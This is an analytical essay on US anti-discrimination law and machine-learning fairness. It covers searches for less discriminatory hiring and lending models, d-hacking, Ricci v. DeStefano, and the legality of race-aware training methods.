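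Laufer and colleagues tried a search like this on census data. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the training records and chose the version with the smallest gap on a separate set. As they trained more versions, the chosen model's average gap on a third, unseen set shrank, and its usefulness did not decline. They also proved that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable. However, a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find one that is almost as good, so the difficulty matters little if the law requires only a significant improvement.

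### When can the developer stop?

Critics in the lending industry complain that a search has no natural end, since the next model might always be fairer. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) respond with a rule for when to stop, which they tested on about four million models.

The researchers used census records on income, employment records from Alabama and mortgage applications from New York, and compared white people with everyone else. For each data set and type of model, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The largest and smallest gaps between the two groups were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points.

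That range overstates what retraining can do, because 225,000 models will include some extreme ones. The standard deviation of the gap, a measure of its typical variation, was between one and about five points for models trained without a fairness constraint. One common type of model had an average gap of 30 points on the mortgage data, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so a lender that merely retrained it would almost always still have a large gap. Adding a fairness constraint lowered the average to 24.1 points and raised the standard deviation to 5.8. This suggests that developers should change the training objective before they try repeated retraining.

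The stopping rule compares the cost of another model with its likely benefit. If u is the smallest gap found so far, the expected benefit is:

expected reduction = P(next model beats u) × average reduction if it does

The developer knows neither factor but can calculate a ceiling for each. The reduction can't exceed u, because the gap can't fall below zero. After t models, the ceiling on the probability is:

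p_t = 1 − [(t − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

Here δ is the acceptable risk that the ceiling will ever be too low, for example 5%. The developer stops when u × p_t falls below the cost of training one model divided by the value of reducing the gap by one unit. If the best gap stays at 4.2 points, the ceiling on the expected reduction is 1.8 points after ten models. It falls below half a point after 57 models and below a tenth of a point after 371. The developer can check after every model without weakening the guarantee.

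In the experiments, the true benefit usually shrank faster than the ceiling. After about 60 models, training another reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Hays and colleagues estimate that training all four million models would cost about $165 on rented computers. Fine-tuning a language model costs far more, but at the $8 per run that Li and colleagues paid, 60 runs would cost only about $480. Hays and colleagues did not test language models, which could need a quite different number of runs.

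Hays and colleagues hope that a firm could show a court the result as proof of an adequate search. A plaintiff's expert could reasonably object that the guarantee depends on an assumption about how measured gaps relate to true ones. In ten of 18 combinations of model and data, the ceiling failed more often than the guaranteed maximum of 5%, in one case 48% of the time. Hays and colleagues attribute this to their simulation and expect the assumption to hold in practice. The expert could also reasonably object that the guarantee covers only the training procedure that the developer repeated. Even a thousand reruns would not show whether dropping one feature, or replacing managers' ratings with a better measure of performance, would have halved the gap.

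### D-hacking

A search can also produce a model that only looks fair. A developer can try models or test samples until the gap between groups looks small, even though it is larger among new applicants. This can happen by accident or on purpose. In *D-Hacking* (2024), Black, Gillis and Hall named the problem discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

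They demonstrated it on Boston-area mortgage data by training four types of model to reduce the gap between men and women. They repeated the process with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
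| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression was the worst of the four by a factor of about two, but a lender that reported only the chosen division could present it as the fairest.

A change in the applicants can have the same effect. Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models on Boston's county and then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 points to 30.6 while its accuracy rose from 82% to 92%, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

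The simplest safeguard they propose is to treat fairness figures as carefully as accuracy figures, by averaging them over many splits of the data and reporting confidence intervals. For candidate 2 in the example above, a test on 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B would give a 95% confidence interval of nearly five points on either side of the measured gap of 4.2 points. The true gap could be close to nine points, or group B could have a slight advantage.

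Black, Gillis and Hall also want developers to record every analysis they run and to register their planned fairness tests in advance, so that nobody can quietly discard bad results. Vendors would give clients an easy way to test a model on their own applicants. Where a regulator supervises the industry, it could run stress tests on a hypothetical population that developers have not seen, and change that population regularly so developers cannot tune their models to it. Courts already expect plaintiffs to show that a disparity is more than chance, and the three argue that firms should face similar scrutiny when they say a model is fair.

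### What counts as an alternative?

Plaintiffs can exploit chance too. Laufer and colleagues describe a model that memorises the firm's old data, selects exactly the people in it who had good outcomes, and selects every new applicant. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in selection rates among the new applicants, so it beats the firm's model on both measures. No sensible court would accept it, but a flexible model can do much the same less obviously. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by its "reasonably projected" performance on future applicants, for whom it must be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates.

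A court would have to judge what is reasonable. Two models of the same type are fairly easy to compare on representative data. But suppose a firm used a simple model because it had few records, and the plaintiff proposes a complex neural network that does better on those records. The court should be more suspicious of that improvement.

The date of the evidence also matters. Suppose a firm had two equally good models, picked one arbitrarily, and learned from a year of applications that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to find past wrongdoing based on data the firm could not have had at the time. But a court deciding which model the firm should use from now on would want the newer data. They leave open how to reconcile the two aims.

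There is also no settled rule on how much accuracy an employer must give up. Black, Koepke and colleagues base their argument on models with practically the same accuracy, though they say the legal standard need not be that strict. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, point out that equal accuracy may not be enough for a business, because some mistakes cost more than others. Under their basic definition, a less discriminatory model may not raise the overall false positive rate or the overall false negative rate, although an auditor can allow some increase.

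The answer for the résumé screener depends on the definition. In this table, the second model is the version retrained for equalized odds, and the last two redistribute the original model's mistakes.

| Screener | Selected from A | Selected from B | Gap | Unqualified people selected | Qualified people rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 105 | 9 points | 90 | 235 | 325 |
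| Equalized odds | 300 | 125 | 5 points | 95 | 220 | 315 |
| Same accuracy | 300 | 135 | 3 points | 105 | 220 | 325 |
| Same error rates | 270 | 135 | 0 points | 90 | 235 | 325 |

All three alternatives are at least as accurate as the original. Only the last meets the strict test of Gillis and colleagues, because the other two select more unqualified people. The equalized-odds version fails even though it makes ten fewer mistakes. The test seems too strict for hiring, where five extra interviews are a small burden.

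The distinction matters more in lending. Gillis and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a lender needs three good accounts to make up for one default. If the table described loans, the "same accuracy" model would approve 15 more good borrowers and 15 more who default, and those defaults would cancel the profit from 45 good accounts.

The last model also reaches parity by selecting 30 fewer people from group A. Some people in that group might sue, arguing that choosing a model by the gap between groups is itself disparate treatment, which is a separate legal question.

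*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a definition under which an alternative must be at least as accurate as the original for each group. All three alternatives in the table meet this definition because none makes more mistakes than the original in either group. The paper's statistical test starts from the hypothesis that no alternative exists and requires evidence to reject it, which fits the plaintiff's burden of proof fairly well.

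Gillis and colleagues also built a tool that can sometimes determine whether a less discriminatory linear model exists. Linear models add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. The tool searches for the one with the smallest gap within the error limits, and it can prove that no less discriminatory one exists. In 18 audits on three data sets, it found a less discriminatory model every time, and the improvement held up on separate test data in 15 of them. In one audit, the gap in false negative rates between people with short credit histories and other applicants fell from 13.9 points to 3.3, while both overall error rates fell slightly.

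The results on the census income data were less useful. Five of the six improvements were smaller than one point because the original gaps were already small. The audits also measured gaps in error rates, but according to *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024), the traditional legal analysis of alternatives considers only whether groups receive equal decisions. The tool can minimise a gap in approval rates instead. If it finds no alternative, though, the lender has ruled out only linear models on that data.

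### Could a plaintiff find one?

A rejected applicant rarely has the data, computing power or expertise to build a rival to a large commercial model, and the developer will probably claim that its data and model are trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for her to train only small models and use them to estimate what a large one could achieve.

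They look for a curve that gives the lowest loss a model can reach at each size of group gap. If the employer's model has a higher loss than the curve allows at its gap, a better model is possible. The plaintiff trains small models with different fairness penalties, measures their losses and gaps, and fits the curve to the results. Cen and colleagues derived a formula, called a scaling law, for how the curve moves as models and data sets grow:

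lowest loss = (curve that depends on the gap) + C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training records, and the Cs are constants. A larger model or data set lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The plaintiff can therefore fit the curve using a small model and data set, then insert the employer's N and D. She needs the size of the employer's model, the amount of data it was trained on, and a small sample of the training and test data. Cen and colleagues say plaintiffs have asked for more than this in past cases.

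The formula has seven constants, so in principle seven small models are enough to estimate them. The published test used many more, with 100 penalty settings and three runs of each, on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features. The predicted curves matched the results well across model sizes, but several sets of constants fitted about equally well, so an employer's expert would ask why the plaintiff chose the set that helped her.

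Nobody knows whether a court would accept such a curve. Title VII refers to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt, and a curve is not a practice an employer could adopt. Cen and colleagues suggest that it could at least help persuade a judge to make the employer share more of its data, which may be its most realistic use.

### Must the employer look?

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that an employer or lender defending a model with a disparate impact should have to show, as part of proving business necessity, that it first made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model. In 2024 they called the proposal novel because no court had yet addressed it.

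Black, Koepke and colleagues base their legal argument on the word "necessity". *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of their case, argues that a model is hardly necessary if reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with less disparate impact. They cite four federal appeals decisions, beginning with *Robinson v. Lorillard* in 1971, in which the availability of alternatives affected the employer's own defence. They also argue that a search is practical because developers already compare many candidate models for accuracy and can compare disparate impact at the same time. A reasonable search would include collecting or estimating demographic data, testing before and after deployment, trying changes at several stages of development, adopting a suitable alternative and documenting why the search ended.

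The wording of Title VII is a serious obstacle to the proposal. Section 703(k) deals with alternatives separately from business necessity and puts the burden on the plaintiff. If business necessity already included a search for alternatives, that separate provision would have much less effect. The four appeals decisions also date from 1971 to 1974, before the Supreme Court treated alternatives as something for the plaintiff to show in *Albemarle* (1975). The 1991 Act refers back to the law as it stood in June 1989, well after *Albemarle*. A court could still adopt the proposal, but it would be extending the statute more than applying it.

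Agency guidance comes closer to requiring a search. The 1978 Guidelines, which are not binding, tell employers to investigate suitable alternatives with less adverse impact as part of a validation study. In lending, Hays and colleagues note that the federal consumer finance regulator called for searches in recent years, before it dropped disparate impact from its rules. The housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that an alternative does not fail just because it costs somewhat more. Gillis and colleagues point out that courts have done little to clarify lenders' obligations, because cases rarely reach the third step, where less discriminatory alternatives are considered. Lenders' search practices vary widely, according to 35 interviews in Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model*.

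An employer's liability may depend on what "refuses" means. On a narrow reading, an employer can refuse only an alternative that it knew about while it was using the challenged model. On a broader reading, it also refuses if it keeps its model after the plaintiff proposes a better one in court. The narrow reading makes a search risky for the employer. If the résumé screener's maker gave the employer the table of candidates and the employer kept the current screener, the plaintiff could use candidate 2 as her alternative and the table as proof that the employer had turned it down. An employer that never asked for a search would leave no such record. The duty to search that Black, Koepke and colleagues propose would remove that advantage.

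## When does using race or sex in training become unlawful discrimination?

An employer generally breaks the law when it lets race or sex decide who gets a job or an interview, as it does when it sets a separate cutoff for each group. Measuring the gap between groups is lawful. Most fairness tuning falls between these two cases, because the developer uses race or sex while building the model but the finished model scores everyone by the same formula. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), found no case law directly on this point, and legal scholars were still divided when Chien and colleagues reviewed the debate in 2025.

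The résumé screener selects 300 people from group A and 105 from group B. If the employer has only 405 interview places, demographic parity requires selecting 270 people from A and 135 from B, or 27% of each group. This moves 30 places from A to B, so at least 30 people in group A lose an interview they would otherwise have had. Whether they have a good discrimination claim depends largely on how the developer moved the places.

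### What the statutes forbid

Title VII's central rule (U.S. Code, *§ 2000e–2*) forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of" that person's race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A narrow exception allows hiring by sex, religion or national origin, but never by race, where the job genuinely requires it. Under the motivating-factor clause, an employer can be liable if the attribute was one factor in the decision, even if it did not decide the outcome. But the plaintiff can recover less if the employer shows that it would have made the same decision anyway (Bent 2020, *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*). An applicant from group A whom every version of the screener would have rejected might therefore win a ruling that the employer discriminated, but not be awarded the job.

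Congress added a more specific ban in 1991. Section 703(l) bars employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, setting different cutoffs or otherwise changing the results because of a protected attribute. The target was race-norming, in which employers graded applicants of different races by different standards. The section contains no exception for good motives, but courts have made an exception for physical fitness tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the Fourth Circuit accepted a test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women, because the two standards took account of physical differences and were equally hard for men and women to meet.

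The credit rules use broader language. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by creditors, from banks to department stores, according to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*. Regulation B goes further and bars creditors from *considering* race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. However, a statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over.

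Regulation B defines a credit transaction to include the lender's standards of creditworthiness, which a scoring model helps to set. A lender could still argue that it considers nobody's race when it trains a model on old accounts, because no applicant is involved yet, but the definition weakens that argument. On the wording alone, a lender that trains with a fairness penalty takes a bigger legal risk than an employer that does the same. For this reason, many lenders keep demographic data away from the people who build their models.

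### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The leading case on using race to correct a disparity concerned written and oral exams that 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took in 2003 for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultancy $100,000 to design the exams. To learn what the jobs required, the consultancy's staff interviewed serving officers and rode along with them, deliberately including extra minority firefighters in this research. The Supreme Court's opinion gives the results.

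| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the lieutenant exam | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the captain exam | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Eligible for immediate promotion to captain | 7 | 0 | 2 |

City officials feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The civil service board split two to two on whether to certify the results, so the city discarded them and promoted nobody. A group of white firefighters and at least one Hispanic colleague who had passed then sued for disparate treatment, and in 2009 they won five to four.

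Justice Kennedy's majority opinion began from the premise that the city had thrown out the results because of the race of the people who scored well, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful justification. The city acted because it wanted to comply with the disparate impact rules, but its decision was still based on race.

The Court then had to decide when that wish could justify intentional discrimination. The plaintiffs argued that it never could, or could only when the employer was in fact violating the disparate impact rules. The city argued that good faith was enough. Kennedy thought the plaintiffs' position would discourage voluntary compliance and the city's would encourage quotas. He borrowed a standard from constitutional cases. An employer that intentionally discriminates to avoid a disparate impact must first have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise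 be liable for that impact.

New Haven fell well short of this standard. Its pass rates easily failed the four-fifths rule, but they established only the first step of a disparate impact claim. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it was refusing an equally valid alternative. It had never asked the consultancy for the technical report that the contract provided for. Weighting the oral exam at 70% instead of 40% would have brought three Black candidates into consideration, but nobody had shown that this weighting was equally valid. Another proposed alternative was banding, which treats nearly equal scores as tied. The Court held that adopting it after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have violated section 703(l).

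A poor score on a fairness metric therefore does not by itself justify a race-based correction. The employer with the résumé screener would need evidence about the screener's validity or about a specific alternative. A documented search for less discriminatory models could provide that evidence, since an equally accurate model with half the gap is much better evidence than a ratio of 0.70.

The opinion gives employers more freedom when they design a test. Title VII "does not prohibit an employer from considering, before administering a test or practice", how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Kennedy contrasted this with changing the outcome for candidates who had relied on the announced rules. Many had studied for months, and Frank Ricci had spent more than $1,000 preparing.

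According to Xiang and Raji, some scholars read *Ricci* as a threat to any correction of an algorithm's bias after the fact. Others think the case depended on the firefighters' investment in preparing for the exam, and applicants make no similar investment when a model scores their résumés. This narrower reading is plausible for an employer that retrains its model between hiring rounds. It helps much less if the employer has already produced a list and removes people from it, because the Court found that the decision to discard the exam results was based on race before it discussed the firefighters' studying.

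### Who can sue after *Ames*

Until recently, five federal circuits required extra evidence from white, male or heterosexual plaintiffs who alleged discrimination, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Ends Heightened Evidentiary Hurdle for "Majority Group" Plaintiffs* (2025). Marlean Ames, a straight woman, alleged that the Ohio Department of Youth Services had passed her over for two less-qualified gay workers, as the ABA Journal's *Straight white woman doesn't have to present special evidence to sue* reported. The Sixth Circuit rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the employer discriminated against the majority.

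The Supreme Court unanimously abolished the requirement on June 5, 2025. Justice Jackson concluded that Congress gave courts "no room" to demand more of majority-group plaintiffs than of anyone else, according to OPB's *Supreme Court makes it easier to claim ‘reverse discrimination’ in employment* (2025). The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Ames had suffered discrimination.

If group A is white and group B is Black, the 30 people who lose places now have to meet the same legal standard as any other plaintiff. *Ames* makes it easier for them to bring a claim, but it doesn't settle whether a training method treated them differently because of race, which depends on the method.

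| Method | How it moves the 30 places | Where the law stands |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific cutoffs | The 30 lowest scorers selected from A make way for the next 30 in B | Unlawful for tests, and very probably for other scores |
| Attribute as a live input | The model can score identical résumés differently | High risk, though some scholars defend limited uses |
| Penalty or adversary in training only | The model gives more weight to features common in B, so more than 30 people may swap | Disputed |
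| Reweighted data | The model learns different patterns from the old records, with similar swaps | Disputed, with a better defense if the records are wrong |
| Choosing among finished models by group gap | Each model selects its own 405 people | Probably lawful before anyone applies, risky once results exist |
| Testing alone | No places move | Lawful, though lenders face limits on collecting the data |

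### Cutoffs and inputs that differ by group

Group-specific cutoffs are the clearest violation because the employer's own records identify everyone who lost an interview. The 30 people in group A who scored above the old cutoff but below the new one did not get interviews, while members of group B with the same scores did. The Fifth Circuit held in *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006) that a city had violated section 703(l) by separating civil service exam scores by race and sex. The Seventh Circuit similarly said in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001) that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score or equalizing the groups' average scores would be race-norming.

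A résumé screener is less clearly a "test". Kim suggests that it might not be one if it relies on historical information, such as the contents of a résumé, instead of measuring how people perform assigned tasks. A vendor that assesses applicants with video games or coding exercises could hardly make that argument. Even for a résumé model, the argument would defeat only the claim under section 703(l). The general ban on treating people differently because of race would still apply, and Kim expects courts to closely scrutinize any method that fixes a proportion for each group.

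A model that receives race or sex as an input when scoring people carries nearly as much legal risk. It can give different scores to two applicants with identical résumés, which makes it easy to prove that race or sex caused the difference. The Partnership on AI compares such adjustments to the point systems that courts have rejected in university admissions. Enforcement agencies have also objected to these inputs. In 2022 Meta settled with the Justice Department over housing advertisements and, according to Chien and colleagues, had to stop using characteristics such as race and gender to target them, though the settlement doesn't bind other companies or courts.

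Some developers want to use race or sex as an input to make a model more accurate. Suppose gaps in employment predict poor performance among men but not among women, because many of the women had been caring for children. A model that uses each applicant's sex as an input can ignore the gaps for women, whereas a model without it penalizes both men and women for them. Deborah Hellman thinks it "overstated" to say that the law bars all such uses. According to Kim, Hellman believes some are probably permissible and others are not.

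Bent's example of a promotion exam is a hard case for Hellman. A city finds that its written exam predicts success for white firefighters and its field test predicts success for nonwhite ones. It therefore weights the written exam 75% and the field test 25% for white firefighters, and reverses the weights for nonwhite ones. Although the city does this for accuracy, Bent concludes that it violates Title VII, because section 703(l) forbids different standards whatever the reason. Hellman's best reply is that a model that weights the evidence correctly for each person applies one standard, expected performance. That is a reasonable account of fairness, but the wording of section 703(l) seems to rule it out for anything a court would call a test.

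### Hiding the attribute at decision time

The usual way around these problems is to use the attribute only in training, through a penalty or an adversary. Kim notes that many vendors of screening tools advertise this approach, probably to signal that they comply with the law. Some scholars agree with them, including Zach Harned and Hanna Wallach, who call it the "just right" solution because it corrects bias without using race to predict anything.

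Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, showed what such a model does instead by simulating 2,000 job applicants, half of them women. Past hiring depended only on years of work experience. The men averaged 11 years and the women five, so the employer had hired far more men. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring.

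The researchers then trained a model to equalize hiring rates between men and women without using applicants' sex at decision time. It nearly equalized the rates by favoring applicants with long hair. As a result, it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old rule would have hired, and it accepted several long-haired men with too little experience.

The same thing happened with real applications to a master's program in computer science, from about 9,000 people, where men and women had nearly equal admission rates. Lipton and colleagues created a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected in the training data, then trained a model with a constraint to correct it. In the test data, the constraint changed 43 students from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other characteristics resembled the men's. *Algorithmic Fairness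 from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the correction favored applicants in fields that women had historically chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over those in machine learning. Applicants who noticed this would have a reason to stay in the traditional fields.

The mechanism is simple. Let x be everything on the résumé, z the applicant's group, and g a calculation that recovers the group from the résumé. Any decision rule that uses the group can then be rewritten without it:

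f(x, z) = f(x, g(x))

The rule on the right has no field for race or sex but makes exactly the same decisions as the one on the left. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be "no less legally suspect." Résumés rarely reveal group membership perfectly, so in practice the model infers it only roughly. As a result, it helps some people outside the group it is meant to help and hurts some members of that group.

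They also proved that, if the model's probabilities are correct, group-specific cutoffs are the most accurate way to reach a given level of parity. Accuracy falls least when the places taken from group A are those of the people least likely to succeed and the people added from group B are those most likely to succeed. A model that doesn't use group membership as an input can at best match this accuracy. In the admissions data, the constraint raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with less than one percentage point of extra error.

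The law therefore encourages developers to use a cruder correction instead of the most accurate and transparent one. That is a good argument for changing the law, but it doesn't make group-specific cutoffs lawful or prove that the hidden version is unlawful. It does weaken the claim that a model is neutral merely because it has no field for race.

### Would the applicant have been hired without the penalty?

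Bent argues that a fairness constraint is disparate treatment on its face, wherever in the process the developer puts it. The person who told the computer to pick good employees subject to a constraint on race had a motive, even if the computer has none, and *Ricci* holds that a benevolent aim doesn't change the nature of a race-based decision. To test causation, the plaintiff obtains the code and data through the lawsuit, deletes the constraint, retrains the model and checks whether the new model selects her.

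Applied to the screener, the test could identify more than 30 people. Suppose the penalty drops 50 people from group A and eight from group B, and adds 20 others from A and 38 from B. The totals are 270 and 135, as parity requires, but 58 people lost places they would have had without the penalty. The 50 from group A have the claim that Bent describes. The eight from group B are in the position of the short-haired women, since they lost interviews because of a correction meant for their group. If group A is men and group B is women, those eight might argue that the employer penalized them for not resembling other women. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court treated a similar objection to a woman's manner as evidence of sex discrimination.

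Kim disagrees with Bent's starting point. An employer can be aware of race without discriminating, and may lawfully do some things for racial reasons, such as recruiting more widely to diversify its applicants. A plaintiff must show that the employer took something from her because of her race, which requires a baseline. But there is no default model to serve as that baseline, because every model depends on the developer's choices about data, features, targets and settings. If five reasonable versions of the screener without a penalty would each pick a somewhat different 405 people, an applicant picked by only two of them cannot easily claim that a place was hers.

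Bent's best reply is that his test compares the employer's program with the same program minus one instruction, so it doesn't need a perfect baseline. He also has to show less than Kim demands, because Title VII requires only that race be a motivating factor. His reply seems strong for a penalty or an adversary, which a programmer can switch off without changing anything else. It is much weaker where concern about fairness led the developer to collect different data or redefine the task, because there is then no single instruction to remove.

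Kim accepts that a model can be unlawful even when the attribute is hidden from it. An employer that used racial data to find close proxies for race and then used them to exclude people would be discriminating intentionally. She sees no problem, however, if a developer finds that a model relies on irrelevant high school activities that produce a racial gap, and removes them. She considers the law unclear for automated methods that keep adjusting a model until the gap is small enough. Most penalties and adversaries work roughly this way, so her argument supports their legality less strongly than her general position suggests.

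### Reweighted data and better targets

Reweighting changes the screener's training records, one step earlier. It counted each qualified member of group B 1.22 times and each qualified member of group A 0.92 times. These weights apply to past applicants and give no new applicant extra points. Kim therefore treats similar steps, such as drawing extra examples from an underrepresented group, as lawful repairs to the data. Bent includes changes to the training data among the race-aware methods he considers disparate treatment on their face, though he accepts that the timing of a correction may matter to a court.

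In Kim's best example, supervisors are proven to rate Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues, and the developer removes the ratings from the training data. White applicants may lose an advantage, but they had no right to benefit from biased ratings. Using the standard reweighting formula doesn't prove such an error, because the formula gives the same weights whether the managers were prejudiced or accurate. An employer with evidence that its labels are wrong can argue that it was correcting the data. If the employer has no such evidence, a plaintiff can argue that it chose the weights by race to produce the result it wanted.

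Changing what the model predicts is safer still. Kim cites a health care algorithm that used patients' costs as a measure of illness. Black patients consumed less care for the same level of illness, so at any given score they were sicker than white patients. When researchers made the model predict chronic conditions instead, the disparity shrank considerably and the model was about as predictive as before. An employer could similarly have its model predict error rates on the job instead of managers' general ratings. Some of the 30 places might go to different people, but the new target would measure everybody's work better.

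### Choosing among finished models

A developer can also leave race out of training, build several models, and use the gap in results between racial groups only to choose among them. This is the search for a less discriminatory model described in the previous section. An employer can be liable for refusing such a model, so it would be odd if comparing the impact of two models were illegal.

On the strictest view, a choice made for racial reasons is disparate treatment no matter how early the employer makes it. Justice Scalia came close to this view in his separate opinion in *Ricci*. He wrote that an employer that sets no racial quota but deliberately designs its hiring practices to produce the same result is still discriminating intentionally, "just one step up the chain". On his view, every method in the table except testing could be unlawful, including changing the target to alter the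 racial balance.

One reply is that Congress wrote both the disparate-treatment and disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, and an employer cannot avoid disparate impact without checking for it. Scalia accepted that the statute sometimes requires decisions based on race, and concluded that it might therefore be unconstitutional, a question for the next section. He also joined Kennedy's opinion in full, including the passage that allows employers to consider race when designing a test.

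The two opinions are compatible if the employer's aim matters. An employer that decides in advance that 27% of each group must pass, and keeps training the model until they do, resembles Scalia's example. An employer that has two equally valid models and picks the one with the smaller gap is much closer to what Kennedy permitted. Kim's point about baselines is also strongest in this second case, because race played no part in training either model, and an applicant whom only the rejected model would have selected had no prior claim to have that model used.

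The timing of a model change also matters. If the employer runs the current screener on all 1,500 applicants, sees 300 names from group A and 105 from group B, and switches models to get a better balance, it has acted much as New Haven did. It would need a strong basis in evidence that keeping the first list would have made it liable. If it instead uses the same figures to choose a model for next year's applicants, nobody loses a result that the employer had already announced. Employers that hire continuously have no clear gap between one group of applicants and the next, so they would do well to record when each model came into use and why.

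### Testing alone

Measuring the gap between groups doesn't change who gets a place, so nobody has suffered the adverse decision that a disparate treatment claim requires. Kim notes that employers and governments collect demographic information so routinely that it hardly attracts comment. *Ricci* even encourages measuring gaps, since Kennedy wrote that New Haven's pass rates obliged the city to take a hard look at its exams. The city's mistake was to act on the rates without finding out whether the exams were valid.

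Leaving the attribute out of everything, including tests, does not protect a company either. Amazon's experimental résumé model did not distinguish between men and women, but according to Stanford HAI it learned to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges. A company can be liable for the disparate impact of such a gap even if it never measures it. Measuring is harder for lenders because, outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally stops them from asking applicants about race or sex, with a few exceptions, including self-tests for compliance.

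### Can an employer justify a race-based correction?

If a court agrees with Bent that a fairness penalty is disparate treatment, the employer can still try to justify the penalty. It might produce the strong basis in evidence that *Ricci* requires. It might also rely on *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed voluntary affirmative action plans to correct a marked imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. Bent defends race-aware models under the affirmative action cases. But *Weber* and *Johnson* predate section 703(l) and the Court's hostility to racial preferences, so few employers would want to rely on them.

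In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) expect courts to treat fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", which they think carries serious risks, chiefly under the Constitution. The university admissions cases increasingly required schools to consider each applicant as an individual and barred fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. This is a problem for algorithms because they work with numerical weights. Xiang and Raji argue that, under those cases, a developer would be safer if it obscured how its model uses race or avoided the attribute altogether. Computer scientists regard avoiding it as naive, because other variables can still act as proxies for race.

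Ho and Xiang look for a better foundation in the cases on government contracts, where courts have allowed explicit numerical preferences to remedy past discrimination. According to FinRegLab's *Affirmative Algorithms*, the size of the adjustment for these preferences must match the organization's own responsibility for past discrimination. If an employer could show that its biased promotion records accounted for 12 of the 30 places that group B is missing, it might justify moving 12. The other 18 would reflect differences in schooling or experience that the employer did not cause.

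This would make debiasing more disciplined than tuning to parity, but it is hard to apply. Few employers can measure so precisely how much of a disparity they are responsible for, or would want to publish the figure, and a vendor that sells one model to hundreds of clients has no single history of discrimination to correct. The contracting cases also concern governments, so a private employer would have to persuade a court to extend them to Title VII, as Kennedy extended the strong-basis standard.

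Kim's more basic objection is that an employer that defends its model as affirmative action concedes that it took something from group A. The employer then bears a heavy burden of proof for changes that may only have removed an unfair obstacle. She worries that this burden will discourage developers from looking for bias at all. Her approach works well for biased labels, irrelevant features and badly chosen targets, but it is harder to extend to a penalty that serves only to move 30 places from one group to the other.

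## Can a government require AI developers to reduce disparities between groups?

A government in the United States almost certainly cannot order developers to equalize selection rates between racial groups, because that would be a racial quota. It is less clear whether a government can hold firms liable for disparities that they cannot justify, as disparate impact law does. The Supreme Court has applied that law since 1971 but has never directly decided whether it is constitutional. The Trump administration argues that the law in its usual form is unconstitutional, and it has made the same argument in court against a Colorado law on AI. The judge has not yet ruled on that argument.

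### From *Ricci* to *Callais*

The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws." It binds the states, and courts hold the federal government to the same principle. It doesn't bind private firms, so a company that prefers applicants of one race violates Title VII but not the Constitution. However, a government may not make private firms discriminate on its behalf. When a government treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling reason and use race no more than that reason requires.

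In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another. Disparate impact liability therefore comes from statutes, and the dispute is about whether a statute may require more than the Constitution does.

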